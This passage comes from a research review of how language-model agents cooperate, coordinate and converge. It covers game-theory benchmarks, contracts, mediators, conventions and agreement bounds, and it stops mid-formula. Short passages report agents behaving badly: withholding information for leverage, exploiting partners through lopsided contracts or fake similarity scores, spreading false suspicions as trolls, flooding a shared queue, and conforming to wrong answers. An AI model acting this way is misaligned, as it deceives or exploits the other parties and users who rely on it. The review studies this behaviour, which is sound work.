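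The proof uses the idea behind grim trigger. The players follow *a* and return to *s*\* if anyone deviates. This threat is credible because *s*\* is an equilibrium, so no player can do better than return to it once the others do. With mediation, the mediator carries out the threat by playing *s*\* for those who delegate whenever someone doesn't. With contracts, each player who follows *a* collects a payment from every other player, large enough that following *a* is dominant. The players propose and approve only that contract, because they expect *s*\* without it.

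The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, and universal defection can remain an equilibrium under every one of these mechanisms. If B will defect in every round, A does best to defect in every round too. If B will defect without delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. If B will reject the contract, A's signature changes nothing. The mechanisms make lasting cooperation possible, but the agents still have to expect each other to cooperate.

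### How six models used the mechanisms

*CoopEval* is also the name of the benchmark that Tewolde and colleagues built to see what language models do with these opportunities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B, counting the two versions of Gemini as separate models. The models played four social dilemmas:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here;
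- a three-player public goods game, in which each player keeps one unit or puts it in a pool that grows by half and is then split equally;
- a short Traveller's Dilemma, with claims from 2 to 5;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral labels so that a model could not just look for a word like "cooperate". Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. The repeated games had an 80% chance of another round, and the models were shown the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a design, then the players voted and the winning design applied to the game.

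The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The figures for the separate games are rescaled from the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, full histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
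| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts had the best average, mostly because of the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts did about equally well, and in the trust game repetition did best. A designer should therefore consider the kind of problem as well as the overall ranking.

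Reputation failed for reasons that the theorem does not cover. All the models except the two versions of Gemini began by free-riding in 50–100% of public goods games and undercutting about as often in the Traveller's Dilemma, so many records were bad from the start. Models then defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. The better rule for judging punishment requires models to see the records of their partners' partners, but seeing those records made the results worse.

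Mediation and contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was usually enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. At least one proposal won everyone's approval between 70% and 90% of the time, with one exception for each mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which helps explain why contracts worked better than mediation.

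Some of the deals behind these averages were very uneven. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Both figures have wide margins of error, but they show how a contract can enrich one party at another's expense, since it can include payments larger than the gains from cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

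### What happens when users switch to better models

People tend to drop agents that earn less than others. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that do well become more common. All six models begin with equal shares of the population. If *xᵢ* is model *i*'s share and *fᵢ* is its average payoff against the current population, its share at the next step is

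*xᵢ*′ = *xᵢe*^(0.1*fᵢ*) / Σⱼ *xⱼe*^(0.1*fⱼ*)

In a population where half the agents always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and half always defect, cooperators average a payoff of 1 and defectors average 2. The defectors' share rises to 52.5% after one step and keeps rising until almost nobody cooperates. If everyone has signed the contract with a payment of 1.5, cooperators average 1.75 and defectors 1.25, so the cooperators' share rises to 51.2% after one step instead.

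The simulations with real models showed the same pattern. Over 1,000 steps, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with no mechanism, rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and reached 1.00 with mediation and with contracts. Models that cooperated reliably with one another earned more and spread, while GPT-4o, which sometimes randomised its choices to "stay unpredictable", became less common. The researchers could not run this test for reputation because the calculation needs separate payoffs for each pairing, which the reputation games do not provide.

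This is encouraging because commercial competition is usually a reason to expect less cooperation. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models. None of them could learn a new strategy, and none had been built to exploit the mechanisms. A company might train an agent to write contracts with hidden advantages, and that agent could spread too. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

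### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Earlier experiments suggested that reasoning can make models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times each. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, while o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, cooperated 16 times. With reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96 to 3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 100 to 96. DeepSeek's model hardly cooperated either way.

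Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of a public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions. The partners then contributed less, and groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *CoopEval*, models without reasoning defected just as consistently as models with it. Gemini 3 Flash allows the cleanest comparison because it played both with and without reasoning, which made little difference under repetition (0.63 with reasoning, 0.65 without) or mediation (0.87 with, 0.85 without). Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so even the versions that don't reason may have learned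 to look for the dominant action.

Differences between companies may matter more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation rates differed 48-fold between models. Four Anthropic models cooperated 69–72% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 2–6% of the time. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned. The Anthropic figures are hard to reconcile with *CoopEval*, in which Claude defected like the others. One possible explanation is that the models in *CoopEval* were told to maximise points, which leaves little room for their default behaviour.

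Defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is rational for a self-interested agent, so a better test of reasoning is whether it helps a model notice when cooperation is in its interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares older models with three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The reasoning models tended to respond more strongly to their partner's strategy. They also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where there is no temptation to defect, while the older models sometimes didn't.

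Some uncooperative behaviour has causes other than the payoffs, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 still withheld information to gain an advantage, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". GPT-4.1-mini almost never reasoned this way but also did badly, because it lacked the skill to do the task. Rewarding cooperation would not have solved either problem by itself, since o3 already had no reason to hold back and GPT-4.1-mini was already willing to help.

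### Too much memory

In theory, seeing more past rounds should not harm repeated cooperation. Under grim trigger, two agents that have always cooperated will keep cooperating however far back they can see. *CoopEval* found that repetition worked about equally well when models saw two, three or four past rounds.

Some models cooperate less when they see more past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that when models played the Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning first, the cooperation rate of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% when it saw one past round to 25% when it saw 80. Gemma 3 and two Llama models cooperated almost every time, regardless of history length.

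In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to training. They compared three stages of seven families of small open models: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, with prompts giving a 99% chance of another round. That is far above the 1/2 that grim trigger needs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

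When the models could see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after further training on rewards. In five of the seven families, the base model cooperated more with the longer history. Most of the drop therefore came from training on examples.

The trained models also responded more to costs. In a public goods game with 40 visible rounds, base models contributed 60% of the time when the cost of contributing was lowest and 57% when it was highest. For the fully trained models, the rate fell from 42% to 31%. This fits the idea that training makes models more sensitive to incentives, but these models still failed to sustain cooperation that would have earned them high payoffs in the long run. None had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may handle long histories better. For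 now, a designer who relies on repetition might do well to show agents only recent rounds.

### Cooperating with a near-copy

Agents that run on the same model may have another reason to cooperate. If A and B nearly always make the same choice, A can expect B to cooperate when A does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this idea into a rule. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, and A thinks that if it switched to defecting, B would switch too with probability *b*. Defecting would then be worth *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*, to A. That is no better than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation when *b* is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for repetition.

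Above 1/2, mutual defection also stops being an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to cooperating would expect 2*b*, which is more than 1. None of the other four mechanisms can guarantee this. But the argument applies only to agents that treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. Many philosophers think an agent should consider only what its choice causes. An agent that reasons this way will defect even against an exact copy, because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

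Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their partner in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in *CoopEval*. Six of the nine cooperated more as the score rose, and cooperated every time once it reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%.

The models gave far too little weight to where the similarity score came from. Gemini and Claude cooperated about as readily as they otherwise did when the score was said to measure agreement on random coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated such scores as meaningless, but sometimes still cooperated when told the similarity was 100%. An agent could therefore exploit others by advertising a false score.

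When the researchers measured similarity with real tests of moral reasoning and personality, the models recovered about 72% of the gains from cooperation. This result comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, where similarity would rank fourth, behind contracts (0.84), mediation (0.83) and repetition (0.77). Kundu and colleagues rank it just above mediation, but they compare it with *CoopEval*'s averages across four games.

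### Contracts and mediators in larger games

The four dilemmas in *CoopEval* take a few lines to describe, and each contract only has to assign a number to each action. Writing a useful contract is harder when agents have to plan ahead. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this with a two-player board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Each player has to cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares, handing in a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player has only red chips and the other only blue, apart from a few green ones for the start and goal, so they often need to use their chips for each other's moves.

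Without contracts, six models broke an average of 32% of their promises to pay. The rates ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. The researchers then let the players agree in advance on which squares each would cover for the other. Software carried out the payments, and a player without enough chips to pay lost all its points. The players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

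Ordinary-language contracts did worse than coded contracts or no contract at all. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish. But players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer of the extra trades they still needed, and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade.

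On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A stronger agent that calculated carefully might therefore refuse to sign unless the weaker one offered it a larger share, and the two would have to bargain again.

Contracts did even worse in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3 produced and traded three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good but gained points only from consuming the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. The researchers also added up to 16 "trolls" that always cheated.

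Honest agents averaged 1,556 points over the whole run with mediation, 1,209 when they could only talk to one another, 1,130 with contracts and 1,105 with public reputation scores. The mediator guaranteed that both sides of a trade delivered, took one step to use and charged no fee. Contracts took several steps, and agents rejected many of them or let them expire. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that fell due, despite a penalty worth twice the value of a traded unit. They made only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone.

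Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance. Their comparison also differs from *CoopEval*'s because in every version agents traded repeatedly with the same seven to nine neighbours and kept a record of how each had behaved. The version with talk alone therefore already included repetition, so contracts had less to add.

The researchers then tried to defeat mediation with trolls that were themselves language models. The most damaging ones wasted honest agents' time with false offers and spread suspicions that nobody could check. For example, a troll would mention a real trade and then claim that the trader was saving its best prices for someone else. The market kept working, but honest agents' points fell by 13%, mainly because they traded less with one another. Mediation couldn't prevent this because a mediator can guarantee delivery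 only once two agents have decided to trade.

### Who enforces the deal?

All these experiments build enforcement into the software. The mediator always applies the rule it announces, and the program transfers the contract payments without a dispute over who defected. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority that can impose payments. Payments are more practical on a commercial platform that already charges for each use and can adjust the bill.

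Payments also work only if agents care about them. In *CoopEval* they do, because the prompt tells them to maximise points. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Teaming Up with AI* that it is less clear how AI agents respond to monetary incentives outside such games, which depends on how developers trained them. An agent told to finish a job by noon may flood the server and leave its principal to pay the penalty, unless its developer or principal has taught it to take the penalty into account. Even a well-designed contract therefore relies on some of the individual alignment that constraint-based methods try to provide.

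## When do agents converge on shared ways of acting, and is that useful?

Conventions, unlike contracts, can hold without anyone enforcing them. If groups of agents settled on good conventions by themselves, designers would get some coordination with little extra effort. Researchers often find that agents converge, but they use "converge" to mean several different things.

Agents may simply pick the same option, as two copies of a model often do when given the same prompt, even if neither has any information about the other. They may also settle on a convention through interaction, as when people in an office start calling one meeting room "the fishbowl". Or they may exchange information and come to hold similar beliefs, such as how safe a bridge is. Any of these can happen without the others. British drivers all keep left even though they disagree about many other things, and two engineers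 can agree that a bridge is unsafe but disagree about whether to close it.

### The same words without a shared history

It can be hard to tell whether agents share a convention or merely act alike. When people repeatedly describe odd shapes to a partner, their descriptions get shorter. A long phrase about an orange shape like a dinosaur becomes "the dinosaur", which works because both partners remember the longer version. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents on this task. One partner described a target shape, and the other had to find it among 20 pieces.

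The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in almost all of them. But the agents averaged about 57 words per turn, compared with about 7 for people, and did not shorten their descriptions with practice.

The researchers then created artificial pairs by matching one speaker's words with those of a speaker from a different pair who had described the same shape at a similar point in the game. Real human partners' wording matched much more closely than that of the artificial pairs, while agents' wording matched almost perfectly in both cases. The agents used the same words because they were the same model, not because they had built a convention with their partners, so they would probably lose this advantage when paired with a model from another company.

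### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether large groups of AI agents can reach a common choice. They released an early version in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

Each agent starts with one of two meaningless labels, such as *k* or *z*, with half the group on each. The program picks one agent at random and gives it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with their current choices. The agent replies with the label it chooses, and the program picks another agent. The prompt calls the others "friends" but does not ask the agent to agree with them or offer any reward for doing so. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers keep swapping the labels at random so that a model's bias toward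 one letter can't decide the result.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, with about ten turns per agent. The weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula describes nearly all the models. Let *m* be the lead of the first option, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. The probability that an agent supports the first option is

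*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At *β* = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support *k*, a lead of 20 percentage points. With *β* = 2, the next agent supports *k* with probability 69%. If every agent chose with that probability, the lead would grow to 38 points. With *β* = 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the lead would shrink to 10 points. A small lead grows if *β* is above 1 and fades if it is below. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours.

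A larger group needs a stronger force to reach unanimity. Even when all the others agree, an agent with *β* = 2 dissents about 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 therefore has about one dissenter on average and will soon have a moment with none. A group of 1,000 has about 18 and will practically never be unanimous. The force has to exceed roughly ½ ln *N* for a group of *N* agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that level, the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with group size.

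For most models, the majority force also weakens as the list of other agents gets longer. Llama 3 70B could reach unanimity in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level needed for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree, so the researchers split them by their choices and restarted the simulation with each group. They repeated this until the groups were small enough to agree.

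The limit generally rose with a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compare it with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because maintaining relationships is very different from choosing a letter after reading a list. In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo accepts that the results show only a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to collaborate on complex tasks. Real agents also rarely see what all the others have chosen.

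Still, following the majority would be useful wherever agents need to make the same choice and don't much care which, for example when picking a date format for shared files.

### Conventions that no single agent preferred

Agents can also develop conventions from a series of private encounters. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, agents meet in pairs and each choose one of two words. Both gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and cannot see the whole group.

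To study very large groups with less computation, the researchers first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of five encounters, then ran the simulations from those probabilities. They used four models, with every agent in a group running the same one, and eleven pairs of words that are sensitive to social bias, such as "her" and "his".

Most groups settled on one word, but often not the one a single agent's first choice would suggest. Some groups exaggerated a slight individual preference, some developed a strong preference where individuals had none, and some reversed the individual preference. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but Llama groups of six or more favour "gay". An agent's initial preference matters only while its memory is empty. After that, the result depends on how the agent responds to its recent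 matches and failures, which can favour the other word.

Chance has a large influence in small groups, so the same model may settle on different words in different runs. Above a certain size, every group that reaches a consensus chooses the same word. This size was two agents for one model and pair of words, and about 10,000 for another. The chosen word can still differ between models. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. A company that tested its own model in a large group might therefore see the same convention every time and mistake it for a natural one. Flint and colleagues did not test mixed groups, where these habits would clash.

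### Options that stand out

Agents that meet only once have no time to develop a convention, but they may be able to use a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same whole number from 1 to 100 without talking. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

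Aharon and colleagues, whose bargaining game appeared earlier, also gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an older study. They measured coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

CI = Σⱼ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of players and *mⱼ* is the number who chose option *j*. If seven of ten players choose one option and the other three each choose a different one, CI is 42/90, or about 0.47. With four options, random choice would give about 0.25.

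When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. People tend to pick what they like, and their tastes vary. When told to coordinate, people matched one another about as often as the models did on the Amsterdam questions and clearly more often on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer more often depended on culture. The models' advantage in the picking task therefore came partly from giving less varied answers, not from predicting what a partner would choose.

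More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Telling models to choose the option most salient to people also made little difference. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to people worked much better, bringing the models to or above the human level. The models evidently had some of the necessary knowledge but did not use it without this hint.

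### Why strangers fail at cat and dog

In *zero-shot coordination*, agents from separate developers have to work together the first time they meet, without agreeing on anything beforehand. Researchers measure this with cross-play, which pairs agents that were built or run separately, whereas self-play pairs an agent with itself.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on nine small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to name the animal. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, without spending points either way. She can also spend 5 points to remove the wall, or she can give up. The players share one score.

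| Alice | Bob | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Gives up | 0.5 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Gives up | No turn | 1 |

"Light on" could mean a cat or a dog, and either code earns 10 if both players use it. Suppose Alice thinks Bob uses her code with probability *q*. If Bob guesses, signalling earns an average of 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. That is better than the safe 5 only if *q* is above 75%. With a stranger, *q* is about 50% and signalling earns an average of about 0, so Alice should remove the wall.

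Most of the models signalled anyway, and their cross-play scores were well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, which worked when its partner was another copy of Gemini. In one failed game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but still chose "on" for a cat as the usual one. GPT-5.2 called "on" for a dog the "natural convention" and did not consider giving up.

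The researchers also had models write programs to play both roles. Here the gap between self-play and cross-play arises because the model writes both halves of a program together, so they share a convention. Half of one program often fails when paired with half of another, even if the same model wrote both. Some programs paired the cat with "on" by treating each as the first item on a list. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and so paired the cat with "off". Alphabetical order would not settle which pairing to use, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

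Some agents were too confident even about their own copies. Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was the same model, which should make a perfect score possible if the model has a consistent idea of the natural code. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the signal.

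More capable models did not reliably do better. The small open model Qwen3-14B found the best strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but the recent GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

A game can also have more than one focal point. In another game, agents had to choose the same lever. One lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others, and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either choice is sensible if the partner makes the same one.

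### A shared rule for strangers

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents the same short set of coordination principles. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any signal it could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles it could equally well reverse. With these instructions, agents based on different models consistently removed the wall and scored 5. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles helped the program-writing models much less.

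This remedy resembles the written principles of constraint-based alignment, but part of its benefit depends on which agents adopt it. If Alice follows the rule, the pair gets 5 even if Bob has never heard of it. If only Bob follows it, he gives up when he sees an ambiguous signal, and the pair gets 0.5. That is better than an even gamble between 10 and −10, but far less than the 5 Alice could have secured.

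The rule can also make agents too cautious. In games with enough rounds to build a convention by trial and error, they kept choosing the safe option and never built one. A pair that always removes the wall earns 5 points instead of the 10 it could earn with a shared code. Hayler and colleagues consider this better than a confident mismatch. That is reasonable for two cars on a narrow road, but less so for two assistants that will work together for months.

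### When everyone makes the same choice

Acting alike is useful only when the task rewards it. When two cars meet at a narrow passage, one has to go while the other waits. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo cars stuck at such a spot, each trying to let the other through. Identical drivers that follow the same fixed rule may wait forever, but they can escape by acting randomly. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to go, they take different roles half the time, which gives them an 87.5% chance of resolving the standoff within three attempts.

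Anthropic saw several versions of this problem in its August 2026 experiments. In one, 30 agents based on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each needed a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

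A duplicate title does little harm, but identical choices about a scarce resource can stop a system from working. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Submitting requests often is a good strategy for one agent, but it fails when everyone uses it. This is the shared-server dilemma from the first section on a larger scale, and it can arise without hostility or misunderstanding.

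Anthropic expects agents to act less uniformly outside the laboratory, where they have different histories and come from different companies. It suggests that a central forum where agents agree on procedures might help, depending on the agents' instructions and how readily the model collaborates.

### Avoiding conflict by working apart

The game-building experiment also shows that a group can look well coordinated because its members hardly interact. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. To add work to the main version, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the group could merge or leave out.

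Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that the group merged. It also measured code sharing, which is roughly how much of an agent's files other agents had written. A group that works closely together should score well on both.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80 agents, they submitted 876 and 980 merge requests respectively, but many of these conflicted and were then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a fairly high degree of file sharing.

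Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace too fast for people. The merge rate therefore measures how smoothly the agents combined their work, not the quality of the result. Keeping to separate files can be sensible, since human programmers also divide projects to avoid conflicting edits, but the danger is that nobody checks whether the pieces fit together.

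Working differently is a clearer advantage when the task is a search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and share what they learned on a forum. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside those assigned sections, and without them the two methods were about equally efficient. But the two sets had only 12 flaws in common. The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, so here coordination made them less alike.

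### How much would full agreement cost?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much information agents have to exchange to agree in belief. The model has *N* agents, which can be people or AI systems, and *M* objectives. Each objective *fⱼ* gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. For a medical assistant, one objective might measure privacy and another honesty. Each agent uses its own information and starting beliefs to estimate the score for each objective.

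The agents agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

Pr(|E*ᵢ*[*fⱼ*] − E*ₖ*[*fⱼ*]| ≤ *ε*) > 1 − *δ*

E*ᵢ*[*fⱼ*] is agent *i*'s estimate after the discussion, *ε* is the largest difference that counts as agreement, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. With *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, estimates of 0.70 and 0.74 count as agreement, and each pair of estimates must be within 0.05 of each other more than 99% of the time.

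Nayebi gives a lower bound on the communication this takes. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method needs at least on the order of

*M* *N*² log(1/*ε*)

bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The bound applies even to honest, perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence would not remove it.

The amount of discussion needed depends much more on the number of objectives than on the precision required. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the range where a number might lie, so finding it to within 0.01 takes about seven answers, and to within 0.001 about ten. But if the objectives have nothing in common, discussing one reveals nothing about the next, so ten times as many objectives take ten times as much discussion.

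The *N*² comes from counting pairs of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves the bound with an example in which each agent has a private number and the objective depends on their sum. The proof calculates what one pair must exchange and adds this up over all pairs. But one message can serve many pairs. In this example, 1,000 agents could send their numbers to a single hub and receive the total back, using about 2,000 messages per objective. The number of messages would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, not its square. The example therefore doesn't justify the squared term, though harder objectives might.

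Nayebi's main conclusion depends more on *M*, the number of objectives, which can be very large. A situation with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible states. If human values had an exception for every combination, the agents might need a separate objective for each state, and no discussion could cover them all. Nayebi therefore argues that people should seek consensus on a small list of values for AI systems instead of encoding every human value. Needing a separate objective for each state is a worst case, since real values overlap and settling one question often helps with another.

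Starting beliefs also affect how easily agents agree. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree once each knows the other's estimate. Scott Aaronson later showed that such agents can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how many states the world has. Without shared starting beliefs, the number of messages Nayebi's method needs may grow in proportion to the number of states. Copies of one model probably start with similar beliefs, so they should need far fewer messages to agree than agents from different companies. They are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

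A convention lets agents coordinate without most of the work of working out each other's beliefs and values. Two drivers can both keep left without comparing their beliefs about road safety, let alone their values. For agents with different principals, a few shared rules of conduct are a much more realistic goal than agreement on everything those rules are meant to protect.

### Agreement and quality

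Agreement is better evidence that a choice is good when the agents reached their views independently. Suppose 25 agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If they are copies that always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent, even though their unanimity looks more convincing.

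Interaction can make agreement even less informative. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, an agent's choice depends on how many others support an option, not on whether the option is good. The experiment used meaningless labels, so it could not show what happens when one answer is wrong. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints suggesting that models also conform to incorrect answers and unsafe values. This problem grows when agents treat one another's messages as evidence. Even a choice that serves every agent in the group may be bad for others, as when sellers' agents match high prices.

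To find out whether a convention is good, someone has to compare it with the alternatives and ask the people it affects. Repeating a test is not enough. In Flint and colleagues' word game, large groups gave perfectly repeatable results, but different models settled on opposite words.

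## How do agents' outputs distort one another?

An agent in a group uses other agents' messages, votes and files as evidence. Distortion occurs when one of these outputs shifts the agent's judgement away from what the evidence supports. This can happen without lying, such as when another agent leaves out a fact, repeats a mistake or gives a bad reason for doing something harmful. Groups can also mislead whoever relies on them even when their members don't influence one another, because agents that make the same mistakes seem to confirm one another independently.

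### How many opinions is a group worth?

In the earlier example, 25 agents were either fully independent or exact copies, but real agents fall in between. The correlation between two agents' errors, *ρ*, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero and have variance *σ*², which measures how widely they spread, and every pair has correlation *ρ*. The variance of the group's average estimate is

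*σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

For *m* independent agents it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent agents the group is worth:

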